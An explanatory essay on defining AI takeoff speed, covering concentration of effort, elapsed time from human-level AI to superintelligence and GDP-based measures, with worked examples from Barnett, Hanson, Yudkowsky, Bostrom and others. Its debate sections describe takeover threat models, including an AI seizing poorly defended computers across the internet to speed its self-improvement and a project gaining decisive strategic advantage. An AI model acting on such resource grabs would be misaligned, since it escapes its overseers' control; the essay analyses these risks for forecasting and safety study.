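# How AI takeoff speed is defined: concentration of cognitive effort, elapsed time and GDP growth

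## What a definition of takeoff speed must specify

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate, defines it more narrowly as the process in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities about as broad as a person's, passes some threshold of capability, often "human-level", and becomes superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization. The entry calls a takeoff "soft" if it lasts years or decades and "hard" if it lasts minutes, days or months. Other writers use "slow" and "fast" for the same distinction or for quite different ones, which causes a good deal of confusion.

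The usual reason to expect a takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* illustrates it with Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex helps programmers finish their software a little sooner, including the company's next model. If Codex does 1% of the work of building a new AI, a more advanced system might do 5% or 50%. An AGI could by definition do all of it, and it would work faster than people and run in millions of copies. Progress accelerates if early systems help a little and later ones help more, but without any such help it continues at a constant rate and no takeoff happens.

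People disagree about how sharply AI progress will accelerate. Those who expect a gradual takeoff think the world will already look strange when AGI arrives, after several years of extremely fast economic growth. Those who expect a hard takeoff think AI will go from relatively unimpressive to strongly superhuman in a very short time, perhaps a few hours. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* points out that the answer affects which safety research is worth doing. It also affects policy. Ajeya Cotra writes in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country can probably impose its will on everyone else.

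### Barnett's list and Shah's three axes

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Matthew Barnett, 2020) collects about a dozen definitions. Barnett compiled them because when he asked people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff to be exact, they often meant something different from what he had assumed. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's hard takeoff, or "foom", a single system quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson denied that one project would pull so far ahead of the others. Barnett calls Hanson's view a "slow" takeoff, in quotation marks because Hanson also thought AI could make the economy double within months. Nick Bostrom defined speed by the time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with bands ranging from minutes to centuries. Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it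 first doubles within a single year.

Eric Drexler expects many specialised AI services instead of one general system. He treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, ranging from the entire world working to improve a system to a system improving only itself with hardly any outside help. Tobias Baumann's *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* tracks the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out. Barnett adds two definitions of his own. A "continuous" takeoff follows roughly the path that people would have predicted by extrapolating past progress. "No takeoff" means that economic growth never becomes very high, with perhaps 30% in a year as the threshold, though somebody could still build a superintelligence.

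Rohin Shah, who wrote up the list for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, reduced it to three axes. The first is locality, or whether one project far outpaces the rest of the world or cognitive effort (the research, engineering and planning that improve AI) remains distributed across many. The second is wall-clock time, the calendar time between human-level AI and strong superintelligence. The third is GDP trend extrapolation, which compares world output with its past exponential trend. On this measure, a continuation of that trend counts as no takeoff, regardless of what machines exist by then.

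A scenario's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the others. One project might outstrip all others over thirty years, or a thousand competing firms might reach superintelligence together in six months. Calling a takeoff "fast" without naming the axis therefore conveys little. Even a forecaster who names the axis must specify more before anyone can check the forecast.

### Five choices

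Suppose a forecaster predicts that takeoff will last three years. Nobody can score the prediction until she gives an operational definition that specifies what she is measuring, which points count as the start and end, how she measures time, and what baseline she is comparing against.

A definition of takeoff speed can track the ability of the best AI system, AI's share of the economy, total world output, or the pace of discovery in fields like batteries and robotics. Cotra prefers to time physical effects, such as progress in those fields, because she finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too "slippery". These quantities can diverge. For example, AI might be able to do a great many jobs that nobody gives it, and for that case Baumann suggests counting the economic activity that AI could take over if people deployed it. Tom Davidson, in his work on takeoff speeds for the grant-making organisation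 Open Philanthropy, counts the cognitive tasks that AI "could readily automate". He requires both that AI be capable of the tasks and that people can run enough copies to replace every human who does them. A highly capable system that was too expensive to run widely would therefore fail his test, even though it would pass one based only on ability.

Takeoff is usually timed from human-level AI, which Baumann considers a poor starting point. Machine abilities are uneven, and computers were superhuman at chess and Go while they still lacked common sense. If "human-level" means matching people at every task, an AI system that reaches it will already vastly surpass them at most tasks, so the term marks the end of the transition. He proposes measuring how long AI's share of the economy takes to rise from, say, 10% to 90%.

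Suppose AI's share reaches 10% in 2030, 50% in 2037 and 90% in 2039. Baumann measures takeoff from 10% to 90%, so it lasts nine years. He also mentions a nonstandard option of calling AI "human-level" when its share reaches 50%, and a forecaster who starts there gets a takeoff of two years. (He suggests measuring acceleration by the difference between the time taken for the first 40 percentage points, here seven years, and the time taken for the next 40, here two.) Cotra sees the choice of starting point affecting current forecasts. People who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately have a milder version of AGI in mind, so their takeoff starts earlier and looks longer than it would under a stricter definition.

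Calendar time is the default clock for measuring a takeoff, but Baumann describes two others. Economic time measures elapsed time by economic growth. He assumes the world economy doubles about every 20 years, growing roughly 3.5% a year, so 40 years of economic time means two doublings, or a fourfold rise in output, however many calendar years that takes. If the economy doubled every year, it would take two. Political time measures change in the relative power of individuals, institutions and values, and its unit is the change in an average present-day year. Baumann finds it plausible that a takeoff would be quite fast in calendar time but much slower on the other two clocks. He acknowledges that economic time makes no sense when growth is zero or negative, and that political change may wander at random. In that case it would accumulate only with the square root of time, so a hundred years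 would bring ten times the change of one year.

*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, an essay that came out of a 2019 summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes measuring takeoff speed by how much useful work humanity can do on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, between human-level AI and superintelligence. If the first human-level AI consisted of simulated people who kept their human values and ran at great speed, a few days might allow enough work for a fully controlled takeoff. This measure is more closely tied to safety, the reason most people care about speed, but it is also the hardest of these measures to apply. The essay describes its sample measures, such as the number of AI safety papers published in the interval, as anecdotal, and since nobody knows how much work alignment needs, nobody could tell whether 400 papers, for example, were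 enough.

The baseline is the easiest choice to overlook, but it can determine whether an indicator counts as evidence of takeoff, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* shows. The lab follows 12 economic indicators and fits a linear trend to each on data up to 2019. It then simulates how each series would have varied after 2019 if the trend had stopped in 2010 and stayed flat. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations counts as strong evidence of takeoff, and one between the 80th and the 95th as mild evidence. In June 2026, two indicators were strong, three were mild and seven were neutral, including output growth, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in private fixed assets, had only continued their old upward trends. They scored as strong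 because the lab deliberately counts a persisting trend as evidence. A series that stays on its old trend would show nothing unusual against a baseline that extended that trend.

Barnett's definition of a continuous takeoff relies on extending the trend, and he raises a difficulty with doing so. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have missed the industrial revolution. Forecasters therefore have to choose which period to extrapolate from.

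### Growth rates and doubling times

Definitions based on output involve converting growth rates to doubling times. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% growth, this is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 9% | about 8 years |
| 19% | about 4 years |
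| 41% | about 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

Under exponential growth the rate stays constant, so every doubling takes equally long. Under hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. Compare two economies that both need 16 years for their first doubling:

- exponential: 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 years
- hyperbolic: 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 years

Five doublings, which multiply output by 32, take the exponential economy 80 years and the hyperbolic one 31. After 31 years, the exponential economy's output has not quite quadrupled. If the hyperbolic economy's doubling times kept halving, the next doublings would take a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on. These times add up to one year, so the formula would give infinite output in year 32. No real economy can do that, so the pattern must break first, but the series is useful for describing growth before then.

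AI could in principle produce either exponential or faster-than-exponential growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes an economy in which machines do the work, so output is proportional to the stock of capital and a shortage of human labour no longer limits it. If technology is fixed, each unit of capital yields the same output every year, and reinvesting part of that output produces exponential growth, possibly at a very high rate. If technology also improves, each unit of capital yields more each year, so the growth rate rises and growth becomes faster than exponential.

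### Speed, timelines and continuity

Takeoff speed is easy to confuse with timelines, which are about when powerful AI arrives. If human-level AI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2050, timelines are short and the takeoff, by Bostrom's measure, is slow. If the dates are 2045 and 2046, human-level AI arrives 15 years later, but the takeoff takes one year instead of 20. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI now expect something like the first scenario, with AGI within a few years and then a very long wait before it transforms the physical world.

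The word "slow" makes the confusion worse. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon (2024) complains that people use it to mean "smooth", and prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". A smooth takeoff may well reach the same point sooner in calendar time, because AI helps to build better AI at every stage, whereas in a sharp takeoff people hardly apply AI to AI development until near the end. Cotra, by contrast, thinks that someone who believes in a slower takeoff will probably also expect a later date for fully automated science. The two claims are compatible, because Raemon is talking about the shape of the curve and Cotra about how much faster technology advances once AI can do scientists' intellectual work.

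A definition should also separate the speed of takeoff from its shape, meaning how continuous it is. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats speed as how quickly AI becomes superintelligent and continuity as a measure of "surprise". Katja Grace, whose work Barnett builds on, measures surprise in years. The size of a jump is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress.

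Take an invented index on which human-level AI scores 100 and strong superintelligence 100,000. Suppose the best system's score has doubled every month for years and goes on doubling:

100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200, 6,400, 12,800, 25,600, 51,200, 102,400

If the score doubles every month, an observer could predict each figure exactly from the earlier ones, so Grace's measure finds no discontinuity, even though the takeoff lasts only ten months. That takeoff is hard by LessWrong's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. If the score doubles every day instead, the curve is just as smooth but the takeoff lasts ten days, which is fast by Bostrom's definition too. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, give a reason to take such curves seriously: a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and if those AIs did AI research, they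 could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

The reverse combination is also possible. The index could grow by 2% a year until it reaches 100, jump to 300 overnight, and then return to 2% growth. In Grace's unit, the jump would be a large discontinuity, worth about 55 years of progress, but strong superintelligence would still be nearly three centuries away.

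## Concentration of cognitive effort: one project or many

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI could improve itself until it outmatched everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, a live debate from 2011 and Yudkowsky's technical paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The two men agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented effects. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put that chance below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

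Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", and by "fast" he meant hours or weeks. He observed that most critics attacked "fast", whereas Hanson attacked "local". Yudkowsky's argument depends more on "local", since he also wrote that it would work just as well if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson answered that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

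### Yudkowsky: gains that stay inside one project

Suppose somebody asks an AI to design a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary engineering problem to the AI, but because it stores its own memories with this kind of algorithm, it can install the improved version and work on the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky thinks human history contains nothing like this. Farming fed more inventors and science taught them better methods, but their brains stayed the same. He compares the difference to a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest collects the same $10 every year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds earns compound interest.

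The loop dies out if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before. Yudkowsky argues from evolution that this need not happen. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *erectus* took to evolve from *Homo habilis*. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he adds that humans got far ahead of other species in intelligence, whereas steeply diminishing returns should have left several species nearly level, much as millions of species are poisonous.

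This evidence covers intelligence only up to the human level. Beyond that, Yudkowsky relies on the many visible flaws in human reasoning, which an AI could presumably correct. Hanson was unimpressed and replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) adds the possibility of a sudden gain in resources. He imagines an AI on a thousand processors that improves itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents many more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement also runs on the larger hardware. Yudkowsky compares this to piling up uranium until each fission sets off, on average, slightly more than one other. He expects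 self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate rapidly, because a smooth course between the two would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. A reader objected below the post that compound growth can proceed at any rate, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast. That seems mathematically right, and Yudkowsky offers only qualitative predictions.

Yudkowsky argues that any rapid gains would stay in one place because differently built AIs have trouble sharing what they have learned. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each form their own concept of it, in effect in different languages, and a change to one system's code is of little use to a system with another design. He noted that AI programmers in 2008 sometimes reused databases of examples but almost never what another program had learned from them. AIs would have to understand AI theory to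 translate improvements for one another, and he thinks the takeoff should already have begun by then.

He also doubts that having more minds makes up for their lower quality. Four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and he expects a thousand scientists who exchange papers to achieve less than one mind that has read all the papers and can connect their contents directly. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* applies this doubt to civilisation as a whole. A crude estimate from neurons and synapses gives humanity about 10²⁶ operations per second. But most people aren't scientists, scientists sleep and spend years learning what others already know, and few of them work on the problems that a self-improving AI would need to solve. After allowing for this, Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as humanity applies to those problems.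 On that view, a project with a tiny share of the world's brainpower could still outmatch the share that works on the same problems.

### Hanson: innovation in many small pieces

Hanson opened the debate with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools improve one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, and suggested that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing and hypertext. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at making tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a useful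 tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's cycle of using tools to build better tools was too weak to count, because better software did not improve the team's brains.

Hanson is sceptical of redesigning the mind from scratch because he thinks minds, like cities, depend mostly on a vast number of interdependent details to work. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one city overtake all the others, because the theory wouldn't supply most of those details.

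Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap widens if a few design choices largely determine quality, or if winning once provides the resources to win again. It narrows if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need inputs from each other. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry left much more room for latecomers. Hanson attributes this difference mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. The two largely agreed on what determines concentration but disagreed about how strong each factor would be.

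Hanson replied that almost every technology starts out with a wide variety of incompatible designs and then converges on standards. He argued that commercial developers have a reason to make their systems compatible, which academic visionaries mostly lack, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that can share improvements.

By 2011 Hanson had reduced the dispute to one question: how large and powerful are the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking? If a few huge insights remain, the first team to find one might use it to find the next, and so on. If most of the value lies in small improvements and accumulated knowledge, no single discovery gives a team a decisive lead. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, says that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to performance in 60 years of AI research. He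 compares the local scenario to the plot of a super-villain comic. He still expected fast growth, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that the shift to a much faster-growing economy would take roughly a decade.

Both men also made incidental predictions about AI short of superintelligence, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews. Hanson seems to have been more accurate about the trade in learned content. Developers now routinely start from a model that somebody else has trained, and train small models on the outputs of large ones. He was less accurate about where the content would come from. He admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and said that expecting human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture was "pure fantasy". Large language models learn from raw text and have come much closer to human-level ability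 than Cyc did. Hanson could fairly answer that this text is the human heritage of content he said an AI would have to inherit. Yudkowsky has conceded that deep learning scaled and generalised much sooner than he had argued it would when debating Hanson.

### Drexler: improvement without a self-improving system

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which people obtain general abilities from a large collection of specialised systems, including systems that develop new ones. As *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains, Drexler expects separate systems to do individual tasks better than any single system that tries to do them all. Improving AI is also a collection of tasks, such as writing training code and testing the results. Developers can automate these one by one, so AI research may accelerate a great deal even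 if no system rewrites itself.

Yudkowsky had rejected a similar picture in 2008. He thought an AI that could do research in biology would need a whole mind, one that could also learn many other jobs. Expecting it to do only biology would be like expecting a global economy that could manufacture toasters but not light bulbs.

Drexler's continuum runs from the entire world improving a system to a system improving only itself. This is useful because it treats self-improvement as a quantity rather than a yes-or-no question. Suppose a system gains ten points on a test in a year. If one point comes from code the system wrote and nine come from new chips, new data and outside research, the system is close to the "entire world" end. If the proportions are reversed, it is close to the self-improvement end. In practice, the gains are hard to divide up because better code may be worth little without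 the new chips.

A system's place on the continuum doesn't determine how concentrated AI development is. A thousand companies might each own a system that does nearly all the work of improving itself, without any of them being ahead of the rest. That would be a distributed takeoff, even though every project would be recursive in Yudkowsky's sense.

### What to count

The 2011 debate was about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs, which an observer could in principle measure. (The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more people were undecided.) But control comes late in a takeoff. A forecaster who wants to know earlier whether cognitive effort is concentrating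 needs another measure, and the obvious ones can give conflicting results.

**Research labour.** A project's share of the people who improve AI is fairly easy to estimate, but this measure counts them all as equally productive. If ten laboratories independently discover the same trick, they have used ten times the effort for one result. Once AI systems do research too, the forecaster has to decide how many people each running copy should count as.

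**Compute.** A project's share of computing power avoids that problem, because chips can be counted. But it leaves out how well the project uses its chips and whether they are training new models or answering customers' questions.

**Lead** is the time the second-best project needs to reach the best project's current level. It measures quality directly but leaves out size. A small laboratory could be a year ahead and have too few chips to run its system widely.

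**Combined strength.** A takeoff is local if one project could outmatch all the others together. This is the hardest of the four to observe, because a project may outmatch the others in chip design, for example, but not in persuasion.

In a hypothetical world, a project called Alpha employs 15% of AI researchers and owns 20% of AI compute. Its best system is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival. The example favours the rivals by assuming that they are all level with the second-best project and pool their work perfectly. It also assumes that the cognitive work AI can do per unit of compute doubles at a regular pace. If it doubles every 12 months, Alpha gets twice as much work from each unit of compute as its rivals do. Its 20% of compute then produces 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units of work and the rivals' 80% produces 0.8, so Alpha does a third of the total. If it doubles every three months, the same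 lead covers four doublings and Alpha gets 16 times as much work from each unit of compute. It then produces 3.2 units to the rivals' 0.8, or 80% of the total.

| Measure of Alpha's position | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of compute | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Lead over second place | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
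| Share of AI cognitive work | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| Outmatches all others combined | no | exactly level | yes |

The top three rows are the same in all three columns, but the takeoff is local only in the last column. Someone who tracked headcount or compute would see a fairly competitive industry in all three cases.

The sums assume that the work of different systems can be added together, which both sides would dispute. Yudkowsky's point about the four chimpanzees implies that Alpha's better system is worth more than 16 weaker ones, at least on hard problems. Hanson would ask how Alpha stays 12 months ahead when its discoveries leak.

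### Why pace changes the value of a lead

Paul Christiano says that a lead of only 12 months in AI could be like getting airplanes 30 years early. A country that had airplanes 30 years before its enemies would have a large military advantage. For the comparison to hold, a year of progress at that stage has to equal about 30 years of ordinary progress.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a slow takeoff as a muddle of political and economic competition. A few big actors, such as the American and Chinese governments, have more influence than the others, but nobody is really in control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, has argued that even a soft takeoff could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough superiority, technological or otherwise, to achieve complete world domination. If technology advances ten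 times faster, a three-year lead is as large an advantage as a thirty-year lead used to be.

The argument assumes that leads stay equally long in calendar time, but Kokotajlo later acknowledged that faster progress might shorten them. Suppose a project is ahead because it has 12 ideas that its rivals have yet to find. If the rivals find one a month, the lead lasts a year. If AI helps them find ten a month, the same 12-idea lead lasts about five weeks.

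Suppose instead that the rivals depend on leaks, and that any secret takes 12 months to get out. Then the lead is always 12 months, which amounts to 12 ideas if the leading project finds one a month and 120 if it finds ten. The outcome therefore depends on whether spying, hiring and copying speed up along with research. Kokotajlo expects them to lag well behind because they depend more on people, though he is unsure whether the lag is large enough to cancel the shrinkage. He concludes only that a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

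Kokotajlo's threshold for concentration is also lower than the one that defines a local takeoff. He thinks 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough for a decisive advantage if it took place in a single corporation at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years. An actor with more than half of world output could presumably win by military force alone, so half is a generous upper bound. Small forces with limited technical advantages, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have conquered much larger societies, which suggests that the threshold could be far below half, but nobody has a good way to calculate it. In the example above, Alpha falls short of a local takeoff when AI's productivity doubles every 12 months, but its third of the cognitive work might be enough for a decisive advantage by Kokotajlo's standard.

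### Between projects, and between people and machines

Cognitive effort can also shift from people to machines, and discussions of "distribution" sometimes conflate this shift with the division of effort between projects. If AI systems did all the research at a thousand firms of equal size, no project would dominate, even though people contributed nothing to the research. Effort would be highly concentrated but still almost entirely human if one government laboratory employed most of the world's AI researchers and used AI only for routine coding.

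Yudkowsky thought a distributed takeoff might be no better for people. He considered a case in which AIs trade insights freely, so no single AI gets far ahead of the others. Humans would then be like a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt any of the new technology, because nobody can install an improved algorithm in a biological brain. Hanson thought property rights and other institutions would protect people in such an economy, since the machines would rely on the same institutions to keep peace with each other.

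Tobias Baumann's measure is the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Hanson seems to favour a similar measure. The share counts all AI systems regardless of who owns them, so it can rise equally fast whether one company runs them all or a million companies do. A low share would not rule out a local takeoff either, because one project's AI could outmatch everyone else's while people still carried out most of the world's economic activity.

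A company could calculate a narrower share, the fraction of its own AI research that AI systems lead. That figure would measure how the company divides its research between people and AI, but not how it compares with its rivals or how much faster it is progressing. If AI led a quarter of the research tasks but progress depended on experiments that took as long as before, the company might advance only slightly faster.

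### Lags and compute in 2025 and 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide a rough measure of how quickly capabilities spread beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025) that they were about three months behind. This supports Hanson's view of leaks and imitation, but does not settle the matter. If progress became ten times faster and the lag stayed at three months, the leading companies would be ahead by the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at the present pace.

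Shares of compute are harder to interpret. *Tom's Hardware* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the year, which suggests that a handful of companies own much of the new hardware. But spending plans include more than AI chips, and the owner of a chip often isn't the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rent computing power from larger companies, so the same machines may count towards Amazon's share by ownership and Anthropic's by use. A definition based on cognitive effort should count compute by who uses it, but companies seldom disclose how much of their compute goes to research.

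Public comparisons of capability depend on models that outsiders can test. A company may use a system internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. If every company holds back its best system for about the same time, public rankings are still roughly right. If one company holds back a much stronger system and uses it for research, its lead can grow while the public rankings stay close. This case matters most for a local takeoff, because UberTool too would have sold only minor patents while keeping its main improvements to itself. To detect such a lead, an outsider would need to know when each company first had a given capability internally and how much of the company's compute the system with that capability was using.

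## Elapsed time from human-level AI to superintelligence

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the speed of a takeoff by the time between the first machine with roughly human-level general intelligence and the first that is radically superintelligent. A secret lead of six months would probably decide the outcome if the takeoff lasted a week, but would matter much less if it lasted fifty years.

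### The start, the end and the three bands

Bostrom imagines a graph of the intellectual capability of the most advanced AI system over time. Takeoff starts when the curve reaches the human baseline, meaning what a representative adult can do with the information sources and technological aids available in a developed country. He fixes this baseline at its 2014 level so that it doesn't move if people later become more capable. Takeoff ends when the curve reaches strong superintelligence, which is "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal", even if the system keeps improving after that.

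Two other points can fall between the start and the end. At the civilization baseline, the system matches the present combined intellectual capability of all humanity. At the crossover, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

*Superintelligence 6*, part of Katja Grace's reading guide to *Superintelligence*, uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible gain. If Google also organised its employees' thoughts, planned their meals and drove their cars, a 10% improvement in everything might make them almost 10% more productive, and this feedback would begin to matter.

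The slowest of Bostrom's three categories of takeoff lasts decades or centuries. That gives people time to try one approach after another, train new experts, campaign, negotiate treaties to prevent an arms race and build whatever security systems they turn out to need. He expects most preparations made before a slow takeoff to become obsolete because people will find better solutions during it.

A moderate takeoff takes months or years. People could respond, but would have little time to analyse the situation, test different responses or solve hard coordination problems. They could use existing political systems, surveillance and network security but couldn't develop new ones. A small group might also keep the whole process secret. Bostrom thinks the upheaval could give small groups unusual influence. If cheap digital workers flooded the labour market over a few years, for example, laid-off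 workers might win higher benefits through mass protests, but would keep them only if they also secured lasting political power.

A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. It could be over before anyone noticed anything unusual, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on what people had already prepared. At the slow end of this range, someone might still have time for a simple, planned action, comparable to opening the "nuclear suitcase".

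The boundaries between the bands are imprecise. A three-week takeoff fits none of the bands in chapter 4, but in chapter 5 "weeks" count as fast. A twelve-year takeoff falls somewhere between moderate and slow. This is harmless for Bostrom's purposes, but two forecasters who want to bet on a band should agree on the boundaries first.

The bands also help predict whether several projects will go through a takeoff together. Bostrom looks at six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the fission bomb and the first satellite, and finds that the second country trailed the first by one month to five years. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so in a fast takeoff the leader would almost certainly finish before any other project had started.

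In a moderate takeoff, the outcome depends on when a project reaches the crossover, the point at which its system starts to drive its own improvement. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the two takeoffs overlap for half a year, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

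### Optimization power and recalcitrance

To estimate how long a takeoff will last, Bostrom proposes a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In symbols, this is dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power (O) is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. It comes from the system itself, the project that builds it and the rest of the world. Recalcitrance (R) is the amount of effort that each unit of improvement takes. If 100 units of effort raise a system's intelligence by 5 units a year, its recalcitrance is 20. If both the effort and the recalcitrance double, progress continues at the same rate.

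The equation is true by definition, as *Superintelligence 6* points out, so no observation could refute it. Bostrom calls it qualitative until someone specifies how to measure intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. He predicts that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he doesn't rule out a slow one. This prediction comes from two further claims, that effort will grow during the takeoff and that recalcitrance may fall, or at least not rise much, near the human level.

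One reason he gives for low recalcitrance is that a new system could quickly absorb what people have already written. He imagines a machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed. It masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks and becomes at least weakly superintelligent. A commenter on the reading guide asks why such a machine would not have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read. This objection seems right, because developers train large language models on an enormous amount of human text from the beginning. Most of the gain from reading therefore comes before the human baseline and can't shorten the takeoff afterwards.

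Bostrom also suggests that a project could buy more hardware once its system proved its worth. If the system ran on a single PC, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much computing power. He admits that a system that already needs an expensive supercomputer would be far harder to scale up. The leading companies, which plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, are much closer to this second case. But a company can run many copies of a system on the computers it used to train it, so it may still gain a large workforce almost at once.

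The claim that effort will grow depends at first on people. Bostrom expects success to attract researchers and money, and *Superintelligence 6* uses renewable energy to test how much money helps. Government funding in OECD countries rose steeply around 1980, but several measures of progress in the technology barely reflected the increase, and some were nearly straight lines. This is a single example, examined quickly, but it gives some reason to doubt that a surge of investment in human-level AI would immediately speed up progress.

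A more basic objection, also in the discussion below the guide, is that projects often attract more effort without ever producing more of their own useful inputs than the rest of the world does. Bostrom would need to estimate how far effort will grow and where the crossover lies, and the chapter has no such estimate. The guide also mentions a different objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects that slower processes will soon keep faster thinking from speeding up progress very much. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would rise as soon as thinking was no longer the scarce input.

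### Three ways to become a thousand times as intelligent

A worked example shows how much the elapsed time depends on changes in recalcitrance. Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, and its optimization power equals its intelligence, I. I starts at 1, and k is the recalcitrance at that level. How long does the system take to reach I = 1,000?

If recalcitrance stays at k, then dI/dt = I/k. The system grows exponentially, with I = e^(t/k), and I reaches 1,000 at t = k ln 1000, or about 6.9k.

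If recalcitrance falls as k/I, where I is the system's intelligence and k is a constant, each gain in intelligence makes the system both more capable of research and easier to improve. Intelligence then grows at the rate dI/dt = I²/k. Starting from I = 1, this gives 1 − 1/I = t/k, so the system reaches I = 1,000 at t = 0.999k. This growth is hyperbolic, and the formula must fail before t = k, where it gives infinite intelligence.

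If recalcitrance rises as kI, the greater difficulty exactly cancels the greater effort. Then dI/dt = 1/k, so the system gains the same amount every year and takes 999 × k years.

The table sets k at one year, purely for illustration:

| Recalcitrance | First three doublings | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| falls as k/I | 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks | about 1 year |
| stays at k | about 8 months each | about 7 years |
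| rises as kI | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years | 999 years |

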